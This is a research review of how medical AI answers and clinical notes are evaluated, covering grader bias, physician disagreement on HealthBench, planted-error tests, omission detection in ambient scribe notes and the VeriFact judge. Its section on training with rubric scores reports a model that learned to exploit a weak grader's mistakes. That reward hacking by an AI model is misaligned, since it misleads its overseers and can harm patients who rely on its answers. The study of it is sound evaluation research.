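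A gap of a few points between two systems means little unless the testers used the same set-up for both. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which built MDIA, a system of linked agents running on Google's Gemini models. One version of MDIA scored 61.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits McKinney and colleagues' warning that graders favour models from their own family, although one system and two graders are too few to prove it. The same concern applies when OpenAI grades its own models with GPT-5.4. MDIA also gained five to six points when Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave it the whole conversation instead of only the last message, because 115 of the 525 tasks include a follow-up question.

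As in the NOHARM study, physicians' low score could partly reflect what they did not write down. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) provides other evidence that the models' lead is real. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on criteria that included accuracy and completeness. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence.

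### When physicians disagree about a criterion

Rubric scoring depends on graders being able to tell whether an answer meets a criterion. To test this, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against the 34 consensus criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses the results. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Almost every case had two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

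The physicians agreed with each other only somewhat more often than they would by chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two graders would disagree by chance in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Adjusting the physicians' agreement for chance gives a kappa of about 0.36.

The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts and the identity of the physician 2.4%, which left 81.8% unexplained. The low figure for physicians means that few are much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points, so choosing more typical graders can't solve the problem.

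Some of the unexplained 81.8% must come from differences between answers, because some answers meet a criterion and others don't, but the study treats all of it as physicians' inconsistency from case to case. Disagreement accounts for about 60 of the 82 percentage points and differences between answers for the other 22, by a rough calculation from the rate of splits. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

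These figures may understate physician agreement across HealthBench as a whole, because they cover only the general, or consensus, criteria. When Farrow and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders, the two models agreed on 71% of verdicts for consensus criteria and 88% for criteria written for a single conversation. Physicians may also agree more often on the conversation-specific criteria.

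### Missing context and true ambiguity

One might expect physicians to split mostly on questions to which medicine has no settled answer. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by their type of uncertainty, which allowed the study to check:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
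| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that graders disagreed, while true ambiguity had no detectable effect, possibly because physicians can agree that an answer to an open question should explain that the evidence is divided. When context is missing, each grader has to fill it in. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child without mentioning age or weight, one grader may picture a healthy ten-year-old and accept a general answer, while another may picture a baby and want the model to ask first.

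Missing context may not fully explain why physicians disagree. Conversations that lack information are more likely to have criteria about asking for it, and physicians split on 30% of cases with such criteria, the highest rate of any group. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing details would leave most of it. Adding them could also defeat the purpose of the test, since real patients leave things out and a good model should notice. A criterion that names the missing detail, such as "asks for the child's weight", would still test this and leave graders less to guess.

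Disagreement between physicians limits how closely any automatic grader can match them. When two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them, so even a perfect grader would match only about 89% of their individual verdicts. HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 reaches a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians (the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met"). According to the disagreement study, this score is largely due to disagreement between the physicians.

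HealthBench's data suggest that a model grader could do better than match a physician. If every case had exactly two physician graders, one physician would score about 0.68 against the other, but a grader that got every unanimous case right could reach about 0.86. GPT-4.1 is therefore roughly as reliable as another physician, but it must be making mistakes on cases where the physicians agree. Reporting a grader's accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases would show how many.

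### Thirteen kinds of planted error

Even a grader that applied every criterion perfectly could miss an error that no criterion mentions. Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens in September 2026 with a planted-error test on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and *LiveMedBench*. They made matched pairs of answers in five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model answers a question from the benchmark.
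2. Two other models decide which of 13 types of error could fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses medication.
3. A further model plants one error and otherwise preserves the answer. It works without reference to the rubric.
4. Software checks the size of the edit, and a model judge checks that the error is present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment.
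5. The benchmark's usual grader scores both versions against the same rubric.

Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist checked whether the errors mattered clinically. Two of these twelve reviewers looked at each of 117 pairs from HealthBench, with the changed words highlighted. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned four types of error that add to an answer or change its tone without giving a directly wrong instruction, such as an invented study cited for a correct figure. Without those four types, agreement was 84%.

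The rubrics usually gave both versions of an answer the same score.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| *LiveMedBench* | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

AUROC here compares each answer only with its own altered version and counts a tie as half a success, so a rubric that always gave both versions the same score would get 0.5. HealthBench Professional is very close to 0.5. Its rubrics have only about two criteria per task, which makes them less likely to cover the altered fact.

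Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how often the rubric caught the error. The altered answer scored higher in 11.2% of pairs, and much of that is likely to be noise, because GPT-4.1 can grade the same criterion differently on a second reading. When Farrow and colleagues graded all the HealthBench pairs again, 13% got a different result. If noise favours each answer equally often, the planted error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs.

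A better grader helps a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by a different model, AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original answers came from a strong model, but nobody had verified them, so some may already have contained errors.

### Why wrong doses slip through

The table compares the 13 types of error on HealthBench. The second column gives the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer expected the error to change care. The third gives the share of altered answers for which a panel of three models judged that the rubric had no conversation-specific criterion about the altered content.

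| Planted error | Could change care | No relevant criterion | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Sends the patient to urgent care needlessly | 72% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 |
| Finding stated too broadly | 67% | 64% | 0.552 |
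| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |
| Fails to ask for information (six pairs) | 56% | 33% | 0.335 |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or a wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target, thought it could change care, yet rubric scores barely reflected either error. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain knows that urgency matters and will include a criterion about calling an ambulance. But to catch a wrong dose, the physician would have to guess which drugs the answer will mention and write down the correct dose for each.

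Even a criterion on the right topic may not catch an error. In the warfarin rubric, "gives the limit on paracetamol" is worth six points. An answer that doubles the limit from four tablets a day to eight still gives a limit, and GPT-4.1 will deduct the points only if it can supply the correct one. For wrong doses, the panel counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug, whether or not it stated a dose. Individually, these criteria had an AUROC of only 0.616, so for most of them the score stayed the same when the dose was changed.

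Longer rubrics alone don't solve the problem. On HealthBench, AUROC was 0.573 for the questions with the fewest criteria, 0.638 for those in the middle and 0.597 for those with the most. Extra criteria broke many ties, but increasingly in favour of the wrong answer, as expected if most of them were unrelated to the error and only added noise.

Criteria that state facts do help, as Farrow and colleagues showed with 490 pairs of correct and false answers from another dataset, MedHallu. A small grader, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.583 with twelve general criteria such as "the response must be medically accurate". Its AUROC rose to 0.785 with detailed criteria from RubricHub, a system that generates a rubric for each question. GPT-4.1 reached 0.794 with the general criteria, presumably because it had already learned more of the facts. The RubricHub result is close to a best case, since the system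 had access to the research abstract behind each correct answer.

### Two partial remedies

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding the 13 error types to the rubric as criteria worth −7 points each. GPT-4.1 then caught 91% of the invented evidence, 86% of the needless urgent referrals and 62% of the wrong treatments. It caught only 31% of the wrong doses, 17% of the wrong thresholds and 2% of the omissions, so the method did poorly on some of the errors that reviewers considered most serious.

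The apparent success with invented evidence was also largely misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated their dates as being in the future. It also called eight of ten older real studies fabricated. A model that gave its sources would lose points under this criterion whether or not they existed. The criterion about failing to ask for information was no better, as about 45% of the unaltered answers met it.

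The second remedy was to search for evidence on each claim with a simplified version of SAFE. The team ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, excluding omissions because claim checks can't detect them. The check isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of these errors that the rubric had missed.

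However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. According to the paper's appendix, these were the same claims before anyone had altered them. Some may really have been false, but claim checks also often reject true claims, as the audit of VeriScore found. Calculated from the published rates, the results for three of the error types look like this:

| Planted error | Altered claim flagged | Original claim flagged |
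|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 100% | 54% |
| Wrong dose | 83% | 56% |
| Wrong threshold | 61% | 53% |

Each row is based on about 36 pairs. For thresholds, the check flagged the right number almost as often as the wrong one, so a flag is very little help in telling whether an answer's number is wrong. The check is more useful for doses, but it still flags many correct ones, which a clinician would have to look up.

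Checking claims against a medical library might give fewer false alarms than a web search. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore for this, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, too many for them to verify, compared with 36 for their own method. The full library would also have needed about 300 GB of memory.

### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Errors that the rubric can't detect don't lower an answer's score, so training doesn't discourage them.

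In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what this does to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on about 12,500 medical questions with RubricHub rubrics, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models not used in the training then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

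With the weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer did only half of what a criterion required, or when it touched on the right topic without making the required point. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, although the training score kept rising. With the stronger grader, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria, and the HealthBench score rose to 0.316.

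The stronger grader didn't prevent a second problem, which comes from the rubrics themselves. The panel compared the trained model's answers with those from before training. With the rubric in hand, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the changes in its ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
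|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly give points for including particular content. In a sample of 500 questions, 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria of that kind and under 9% to checking that statements were correct or that something undesirable was absent. During training, answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on included content and 22.5% on correctness or the absence of something undesirable.

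Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They trained each version only once, and the ratings came from language models, not physicians. None of the RubricHub criteria carried negative points, so training on rubrics like HealthBench's, which can deduct points for mistakes the physicians foresaw, might do less damage. But the planted errors show that the physicians who wrote those rubrics left many mistakes unforeseen.

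Other papers propose changes to training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model never trains on exactly the same criteria twice. It measures success by the gap between the training grader's score and a stronger grader's score on the same criteria. That gap would reveal a model that fools its grader, but a wrong dose that no criterion mentions would leave both scores unchanged.

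A developer therefore needs a measure of factual accuracy that doesn't depend on the rubric. OpenAI has an automated monitor that flags possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health answers. The company reported in June 2026 that the share of answers with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months. That is encouraging, but how convincing it is depends on how well the monitor has been shown to catch errors like a wrong dose. OpenAI could test this by planting known errors in answers and checking how many the monitor flags.

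## Asking a model what is missing: patient answers and consultation notes

The completeness scores described so far mostly depend on a list that someone wrote in advance for the question or patient. Few real answers and notes come with one. It takes less work to show a model judge the text and ask whether anything important is missing, but an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. If a note lists a drug at 50 mg when the patient said she takes 5 mg, the judge can compare the "50" with the transcript. If the note leaves the drug out, every sentence in it may still be correct.

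Clinicians may also have trouble noticing what is missing. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, suggest that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement on the page, but to notice an omission has to remember the conversation, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

### How often AI-written notes leave things out

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. Biro and colleagues had residents read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial scribes and found errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4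 the transcripts of 14 simulated visits. The largest of these studies is *One note in three*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes.

| Audit | Notes | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | 86% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | 76% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 | 54% |
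| Fox and colleagues | 565 | 23% |

The last figure is much lower partly because Fox and colleagues counted omissions differently. Kernberg's and Anderson's teams graded notes against checklists of expected items, which makes omissions easy to count. Fox and colleagues had one model propose candidate errors, then told the same model and one from another developer to reject any they could reasonably dispute. Omissions are easy to dispute because details can be left out on purpose to keep a note short. The team's companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that 6% of the proposed omissions survived, compared with 32% of the proposed dose errors. When the team replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of the same candidates, the share that survived rose from 9% to 79%.

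The share of notes with an omission may be easier to compare across studies. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues report that 18% of those notes had accidental omissions.

Some of these omissions are dangerous. In Anderson and colleagues' audit, nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved omissions. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

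### Three rubrics and three judges

In April 2026, DeLucia and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether model judges can tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. They tried three kinds of rubric:

- a three-point scale for whether the answer omits something of great, little or no clinical significance;
- a five-point scale based on the harm the omissions could cause;
- a checklist for the particular question, scored as the share of items met.

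The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini.

One of the two datasets, MedExpert, has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about young adults' mental health and prenatal care. Five models answered each question, and clinicians listed the omissions in the 540 answers and graded their severity. DeLucia and colleagues classed 34% of the answers as incomplete, meaning that the worst omission was at least moderate. MedExpert's clinicians also marked false statements. For *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), five clinicians double-checked a sample of those labels.

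The other dataset was a selection of 1,281 synthetic HealthBench questions in which the user is not a health professional. GPT-4.1 checked the "ideal" answer supplied with each question against the physicians' criteria, and an answer that met fewer than 75% of them counted as incomplete. By that standard, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete. These labels are less direct, because no clinician judged whether the answers were complete.

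AUROC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, apart from one circular result explained below. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale did best. OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage over the ordinary Llama model.

These scores are too low to save clinicians any work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

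### Why F1 rose and AUROC did not

DeLucia and colleagues also tried more detailed prompts for the two rating scales, with instructions for the judge to search for missing information, four steps to follow and examples that clinicians had graded. The table shows results on HealthBench with the five-point scale. The last row shows how a program that calls every answer incomplete would score, calculated from the share of incomplete answers.

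| Judge | Incomplete answers caught | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, plain prompt | 27% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, better prompt | 68% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, plain prompt | 68% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini, better prompt | 84% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Calls every answer incomplete | 100% | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The better prompt made the judges stricter, so they failed more answers. This raised F1 because most of the answers were incomplete. But AUROC depends only on whether incomplete answers score lower than complete ones, and that order changes little when a judge marks everything down. None of the judges in the table clearly beats a program that fails every answer. On MedExpert, that program would get an F1 of 0.51, and the best judge got 0.52.

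The one apparent exception was Llama on HealthBench with the three-point scale, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. The plain prompt had flagged only 4% of the incomplete answers, so it probably gave nearly all answers similar scores, leaving little difference by which to rank them. The improved AUROC is still no higher than Llama's 0.65 with the five-point scale and a plain prompt.

The checklist scored far higher on HealthBench, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93, but this result is circular because GPT-4.1 had produced the "correct" labels by checking the answers against the physicians' criteria, and the judges then checked the same answers against the same criteria. The high score shows that models agree about whether a listed item is present, which fits MedFactEval's success with listed facts. On MedExpert, where the judges had to write the checklist themselves, AUROC fell to 0.50 or 0.51.

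### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can call an answer incomplete and miss the gap that worried the clinician. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on her abdomen, but the judge listed other omissions: advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make lifting unsafe.

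Among 8,725 cases in which the judge's label and the reference label were both "incomplete", the reasons matched fully in 24.6%, overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. Software that rewrote an answer to fill the gap the judge identified would therefore often leave the clinician's concern unaddressed. But the judge's reason may also be reasonable, and two clinicians might name different gaps too, so the 24.6% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate of full matches between pairs of clinicians. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, although it was also one of the judges being tested.

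The better prompts changed the kind of mistake the judges made. With the three-point scale, judges that passed an incomplete answer had shown no awareness of the omission in 77% of cases. The better prompt cut this to 50%, but almost all of that drop was offset by a 27-point rise in the share of cases where the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant.

All three judges are now well behind the leading models, and a newer model might do better. The study's explanation of why F1 can mislead doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

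### Five hundred pairs of notes

Omissions in consultation notes are easier to define, because the transcript records what the clinician and patient said. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released a planted-error test of 500 pairs of notes. The two notes in a pair are the same except for one fact that the team had removed, added or altered. They built the pairs in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a good note should contain.
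2. Three model critics look for unsupported facts, trivia, missing essentials and information from outside the transcript. The team corrects the list once and discards it if serious problems remain.
3. A model uses the list to correct the existing note, which becomes the clean version.
4. The team plants one error, and models from different developers check the edit.

The team tested the first step using consultations they had written themselves, along with their own lists of facts. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts from the lists that passed the critics.

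The edits were difficult because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed the check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

### Errors in the clinicians' own notes

Fox and colleagues had to correct the existing notes because clinicians' notes, the usual answer key, turned out to be unreliable. They compared the notes with the transcripts in two public datasets: PriMock57, which contains British primary care consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench, which contains simulated American clinic visits. They called a discrepancy "material" if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient's condition.

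| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes checked | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| The same, without missing facts | 4.8 | 3.0 |

All 98 notes had at least one. One note recorded a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

The first row of averages probably makes the notes look worse than they are. A single model did the audit under strict instructions, and PriMock57's notes are short summaries by design, so many of the missing facts may have been reasonable to omit. The last row, calculated from the published counts, excludes missing facts and still shows three to five wrong, unsupported or overconfident statements per note.

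### What the judges noticed

The team tested eight versions of a model judge, which differed in three ways. Each version either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing information. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it gave its verdict either once or eight times. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

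All eight judges did well on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poorly on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Half of them had no instruction to look for omissions, so the low end of the omissions range is a little unfair. The four that had the instruction scored 0.54 to 0.63.

In practice a judge sees one note, without a complete version to compare it with. The best of the eight flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes-or-no version caught 42% of the omissions but also flagged 32% of the complete notes. As in the Johns Hopkins study, changing the instructions mostly changed how often the judge flagged notes.

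These judges also answered without reasoning first. With a large reasoning budget, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions in a smaller set of pairs. A Gemini model flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of complete notes. The figures for single notes therefore depend on the model and its settings, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained in both tests.

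AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine that Fox and colleagues discuss, found a similar gap even when models saw the original document beside the edited one. The paper attributes this to the way language models attend to words in the text, since missing words give them nothing to attend to.

### List the facts, then check each one

The remedy is to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything is missing. MED-OMIT had already used a list of facts to measure omissions in medical summaries in 2023.

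Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a pipeline of model calls. The first call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. The second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. Further calls decide whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second version puts the whole procedure into one prompt. Software that automatically rewrites prompts produced these instructions, but the prompt worked poorly until the model had room to reason. The model scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The results below use the majority result from three runs.

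| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | About $0.05 per run |

Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 49 of them and 22 complete notes, while the single prompt would flag 74 of them and 50 complete notes. Both would miss well over half of the omissions. The prompt finds more, but the clinician has to search the whole transcript after each flag, whereas the pipeline's flag might identify the missing detail, such as a clindamycin allergy.

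The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

The number of omissions caught also depends on how the verdicts are combined. On average, the full pipeline found 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. The two figures are close because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, flagging those that fell below a pass mark for the share of facts found caught 7.6% of the omissions. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

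The pipeline's average is also poor at detecting added or altered content, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.98 for the single prompt, because an invented fact doesn't remove any listed fact. A hospital that used the average would need a second check for invented content.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions fail when the main statement of a fact is missing from a note but the fact still appears elsewhere in it. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusion. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four, about as many as would be expected from false alarms alone.

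The check looks for the fact anywhere in the note, so it does not flag a fact that was removed from one place but remains in another. This is arguably correct, because the information is still there. In 37 of the 61 pairs of this kind, the remaining copy was in the assessment and plan, where most readers would look. But in 55 of the 61 it was under a different heading from the removed copy, so someone who read only the original section would miss it. Checking each section separately might help, although Fox and colleagues have not tested this.

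If these notes don't count as incomplete, the catch rates rise to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt, but both still miss most of the omissions.

### Real notes and the makers of the test

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They released the pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results. The pipeline also resembles the method used to build the test, which could give it an advantage. However, a deliberately crude checker that used different prompts, and the judge model to extract the facts, ordered the pairs about as well, so the resemblance is less likely to explain the whole gain.

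Few clinicians took part. One of the study's authors, a physician, reviewed 70 items in 58 minutes. He agreed with the pipeline in all ten cases where it and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. But in a separate blind check of ten facts that the pipeline had labeled critical, he agreed that one was critical, and six after a second look with more information, though he considered all ten clinically relevant. An independent clinician graded the severity of 12 errors from the scribe audit, but no outside clinician reviewed the judges' verdicts on these notes.

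The errors were also artificial, with one per note. The team therefore ran both versions on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The false alarms rose sharply:

| | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Some of those false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict audit rejected. Even so, a clinic couldn't adopt the published pass marks unchanged. With a new pass mark chosen on these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it seemed to identify the same missing fact as the audit, judging by shared words.

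### Physicians checking AI drafts

Biro and colleagues also tested how people handle planted errors, in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

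Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This suggests that people, unlike the model judges, aren't especially bad at noticing omissions, although Biro and colleagues' earlier paper suggested they were. But the study had only 20 physicians and four flawed drafts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task was also different, because the physicians were checking replies to messages without a transcript. Other published catch rates, on easier tasks, go as high as 92%.

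The physicians still missed most errors of both kinds, so a clinician's sign-off is weak protection against errors that a model judge overlooks. A flag that names the missing fact might help, because a doctor can check whether a note mentions an allergy without remembering the whole conversation. Researchers could test this by repeating the planted-error study on consultation notes and showing flags to half of the physicians.

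## Automated judges of clinical documents: VeriFact, PDSQI-9 and a German hospital audit

A consultation note can be checked against one transcript, but a discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, and the evidence for it is spread over dozens of notes by doctors, nurses and radiologists. For one dataset of 200 discharge summaries, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking statements against patients' records. A model judge could do this far more cheaply, if its verdicts are good enough.

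### From the record to a verdict

VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) at Stanford introduced in *VeriFact*, works in five steps.

1. It splits the summary into statements. These are either whole sentences or single claims that a language model extracts.
2. It splits the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the results as facts, each with its date and type of note.
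3. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
4. A model judge reads the statement beside those facts and gives a verdict with a reason. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the statement, "not supported" that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" that the record doesn't mention it.
5. It reports the share of statements with each verdict.

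VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 statements in one machine-written summary, about a man with an infected bile duct, as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One of the two unsupported statements was that doctors had intubated the man because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, they had done it for a procedure. The other was that he had a history of heart muscle disease, which VeriFact labelled "not supported" because the retrieved facts didn't mention it. By the definitions above, the label should have been "not addressed".

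VeriFact's verdicts depend heavily on its search. When the search retrieved five facts per statement, one version agreed with clinicians on 72.8% of the sentences in machine-written summaries. When it retrieved 50, agreement rose to 92.7%. Many rejected statements were therefore true, but the search had missed the evidence for them.

The order of the facts given to the judge can change its verdict. One statement said that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. With the facts sorted by relevance, the judge rejected the statement because other notes attributed the confusion to an infection. With the facts in date order, it accepted the statement, citing a nurse's note that he had taken Ambien instead of methadone, though the nurse hadn't written that this caused the confusion. The order made little difference to VeriFact's average agreement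 with clinicians, so reversals like this one can go unnoticed in the average.

VeriFact measures whether the patient's record supports the statements in a summary, so a summary that repeats a misdiagnosis from the record will pass. Chung and colleagues also state that VeriFact can't detect omissions.

### What 93.2% agreement is worth

To test VeriFact, the Stanford team took the discharge summaries of 100 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and had Llama 3.1 70B write a second summary for each. The current release of the data contains 13,070 statements (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. If all three labels differed, other clinicians settled the disagreement.

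*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) says that the published VeriFact study found 93.2% agreement between VeriFact and the clinicians, compared with at most 88.5% between clinicians. The study's preprint, which used a slightly larger version of the dataset, shows how such percentages arise.

| Statements | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the clinicians' reference |
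|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Machine-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The preprint's headline compares VeriFact's 92.7% agreement on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on single claims. When both are measured on single claims, VeriFact is level with the clinicians. Using a majority label as the reference also favours the automated judge, as it does in SourceCheckup and K-QA. Each VeriFact figure is also the best of 72 combinations of settings, selected on the same labels used to score it.

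VeriFact did much worse on clinician-written summaries, partly because the clinicians knew things that weren't in the available notes. Merging the two negative verdicts raised agreement on these summaries to about 79%. VeriFact can often tell that a statement lacks support without being able to tell whether it contradicts the notes or adds new information. The difference matters because a doctor would correct a contradiction but might keep new information.

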